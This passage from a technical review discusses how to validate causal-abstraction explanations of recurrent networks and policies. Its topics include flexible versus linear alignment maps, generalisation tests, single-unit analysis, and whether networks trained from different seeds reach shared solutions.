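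Experiments suggest that this can happen in practice. In one task, a small non-recurrent network saw two pairs of objects and had to decide whether it was true that both pairs matched or neither did. With a flexible map, Sutter and colleagues reached over 80% accuracy on this two-choice task even in networks with random, untrained weights. In trained networks, linear maps fit the early layers better than the last one, which seemed to show where the variables were, but this difference disappeared with the flexible map.

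They also tested Pythia language models on completing sentences with the right name. The flexible map gave near-perfect swaps in untrained models of every size, and it also aligned the algorithm with trained models too small to learn the task. A misleading success can therefore occur without the fifth assumption. A 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, yet an eight-layer map fitted it almost perfectly throughout training. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's performance.

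None of these networks was recurrent, and the second assumption may be less likely to hold for a recurrent control policy. A policy that settles into a limit cycle gradually loses the differences between its past states, although the theorem requires only that some trace of them remain. But even untrained recurrent networks can preserve a great deal of information about the past, so a flexible map would have plenty of information to use. Fitting the same map to an untrained copy of the policy is therefore a useful control, because if swaps work equally well there, they are not evidence of anything the policy learned.

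### Limiting the map and testing new cases

Sutter and colleagues recommend allowing only linear maps when there is reason to believe that the network stores the relevant variables linearly. Without such a reason, the researcher faces the dilemma in the paper's title, which is that the map's accuracy has to be balanced against its complexity and there is no agreed way to do this.

Some recurrent networks violate the assumption of linearity. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) used rotated swaps to look for a separate subspace for each position in a sequence that a GRU had to repeat. As Geiger, Harding and Icard describe the result, small networks instead stored each symbol as a direction and its position as the size of the activity along that direction. For example, AB might be stored as a + 0.1b, and BA as b + 0.1a. Both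 positions use the same two directions, so no linear subspace contains the first symbol alone. A researcher who allowed only linear maps would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't store the sequence by position.

Another reply is that the theorem proves only that a suitable map exists, not that a researcher can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues' map failed on sentences with names it had not been trained on. This is strong evidence that the map had memorised particular cases, and that tests on new cases can expose such memorisation.

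Geiger and colleagues base their reply on such tests. They accept that a network implements an algorithm, in a minimal sense, whenever some map between the two makes the interventions match. But they deny that every such match is a good explanation, because a good one should predict behaviour beyond the cases used to find it. Suppose the explanation is that a child compares shapes and facial expressions by judging whether each pair is the same. The child should then be able to use the same method for arrows. If the child fails, the explanation was too broad.

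For a policy, this means fitting the map on some mazes and testing it on mazes with different layouts, or fitting it on short walks and testing it on long ones. Holding out random rollouts is a weaker test, since they may closely resemble those used for fitting. The theorem does not rule out a complicated map that passes a particular new test, but each new kind of situation in which the map works makes memorisation a less likely explanation.

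Swapping only the variables named in an explanation also fails to test the implied claim that everything else is irrelevant. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) proposes an error measure that includes interventions on the parts an explanation treats as inert. In the robot example, a researcher would also swap the units that supposedly have nothing to do with counting. If the robot then stops at a different time, the explanation is incomplete.

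### Is a single unit the right thing to test?

Even a simple variable, such as whether two inputs are equal, may require two units. Geiger and colleagues give an example in which one unit equals x₁ − x₂ when that is positive and zero otherwise, and a second unit does the same for x₂ − x₁. The inputs are equal only when the two units are equal, so neither unit alone encodes equality. Ablating either one would still affect behaviour.

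In some networks, the choice of units is arbitrary. If the recurrent update and readout are linear, a researcher can rotate the hidden state and adjust the weights to compensate. The new network will give the same outputs from different units, so no experiment on behaviour could show that one set of units was the real one.

A ReLU applied to each unit has a kink where its input crosses zero, and a linear map can't remove that kink. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) use this fact to argue for analyzing single units. They consider two layered networks whose activity is related by a linear map in each of two adjacent layers. If the task makes use of every unit's nonlinearity, the units in the first of those layers must also match one to one, apart from rescaling. They prove a similar result for softplus.

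The guarantee weakens if a network has more units than its task needs:

share of units matched ≥ units the task requires / units in the layer

If a task requires 50 units and the layer has 512, the theorem guarantees a match for only about 10% of the layer's units. It also doesn't imply that a matched unit carries a variable people would recognise. The difference between softplus and tanh networks in Saha and colleagues' ablations fits the idea that the activation function affects how useful single units are. However, the main theorems do not cover the tanh functions and gates in GRUs and LSTMs.

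A fixed direction may also be the wrong target for an intervention. *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2026) analysed linear networks that had to reproduce a number after a delay. Keeping the weights small favoured a single direction that held the number throughout the delay. Keeping total activity small favoured a chain of many directions, with the signal growing as it passed along them until the network needed it.

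Suppose a signal passes along a chain of four units, doubling at each step, so that the units hold 1, 2, 4 and 8 in turn, and the network reads its answer from the last unit at step 4. The last unit accounts for about 75% of the total squared activity. But at step 1, adding 0.1 to the first unit changes the answer by 0.8, while adding 0.1 to the last unit has no effect because the change is gone by step 4. Swapping the same unit between step 1 of one run and step 3 of another would fail even though the network retains the signal perfectly. Interchange tests should therefore compare swaps at matching times with swaps at different times before ruling out a memory.

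### Does a role hold across conditions and tasks?

An average accuracy can fail to show where an explanation works. If swaps between runs succeed 81% of the time, the explanation may be slightly unreliable everywhere. It may also be fully correct in 90% of situations and fail whenever either run comes from the other 10%, which gives the same average (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81). *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) distinguishes these cases by testing which pairs of inputs are interchangeable. It sorts the inputs into groups within which swaps nearly always work, then trains a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

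Grant and colleagues found that swaps in the counting networks failed more often when the counts were large or far apart. "This direction carries the count" was therefore a better description for small numbers than for large ones. The networks had more practice with small numbers during training, which may be part of the reason.

A unit can also play different roles in different tasks performed by the same network, so swapping its value between runs of one task does not establish a general role. If a unit carries distance to the goal, whatever the goal is, copying its value from a run towards food into a run towards water should change the second run as predicted. If swaps have the predicted effect only within each task, the unit may carry a different variable in each task, or the policy may use the same variable differently.

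### Do networks with different seeds share a solution?

Unit numbers are arbitrary across training runs, because swapping two units along with all their weights leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. A claim about unit 7 can therefore apply to another network only if it is restated as a claim about a unit, group or direction with the same role. Whether the other network has such a counterpart depends on how similar the two networks' solutions are.

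The evidence is mixed on whether networks trained on the same task develop the same internal solution. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) found that networks with identical training settings could reach qualitatively different solutions. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reported that networks that learned to switch between rhythms developed different internal structures depending on their starting weights. However, the relative independence of the units behind one slow rhythm was largely the same across runs, so some roles were more stable than others.

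In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) made the largest comparison, training 3,400 networks on four tasks with 50 random starts per condition. They compared how the hidden states evolved, how similar the recurrent weights were after reordering the units to match as closely as possible, and how much performance varied on trials with longer delays or durations than in training.

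| Change in training | Hidden-state dynamics | Weights | Performance on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| Stronger reshaping of internal activity by training | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| Larger network | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Penalty favouring sparse or low-rank weights | More alike | More alike | More alike |

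On hard tasks, an explanation in terms of dynamics is therefore more likely to carry over to another seed than one in terms of particular connections. This need not contradict Yamins and Nayebi's prediction that hard tasks will make units match, because their theorem applies to networks with few spare units, while Huang and colleagues used 128-unit tanh networks in most of their experiments. Harder tasks also moved the weights further from their random starting values, which could make the weights differ more across seeds without changing what the units do.

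Agreement between seeds doesn't prove that a task requires the shared solution. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, trained 40 standard networks (ten seeds at each of four scales of starting weights) to add up whichever of two noisy inputs a context signal selected. All 40 stored the running total along lines of fixed points. Qian and Pehlevan then trained further networks with a penalty if their activity could linearly predict a standard network's activity. These networks also learned the task, but used oscillating activity instead of fixed points. The 40 networks had agreed because ordinary training favours one kind of solution, so more seeds would probably not have revealed the other.

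All these comparisons used networks trained on known correct outputs. Policies trained on reward also influence their own training data through their actions, so their solutions could vary more from network to network. Hawes and Nolan's clamps suggest that the main directions play the same role in different track-running networks. To show the same for influential units, a researcher would have to choose units in each new network by a fixed rule, predict how a swap will change the stopping place, and test the prediction.
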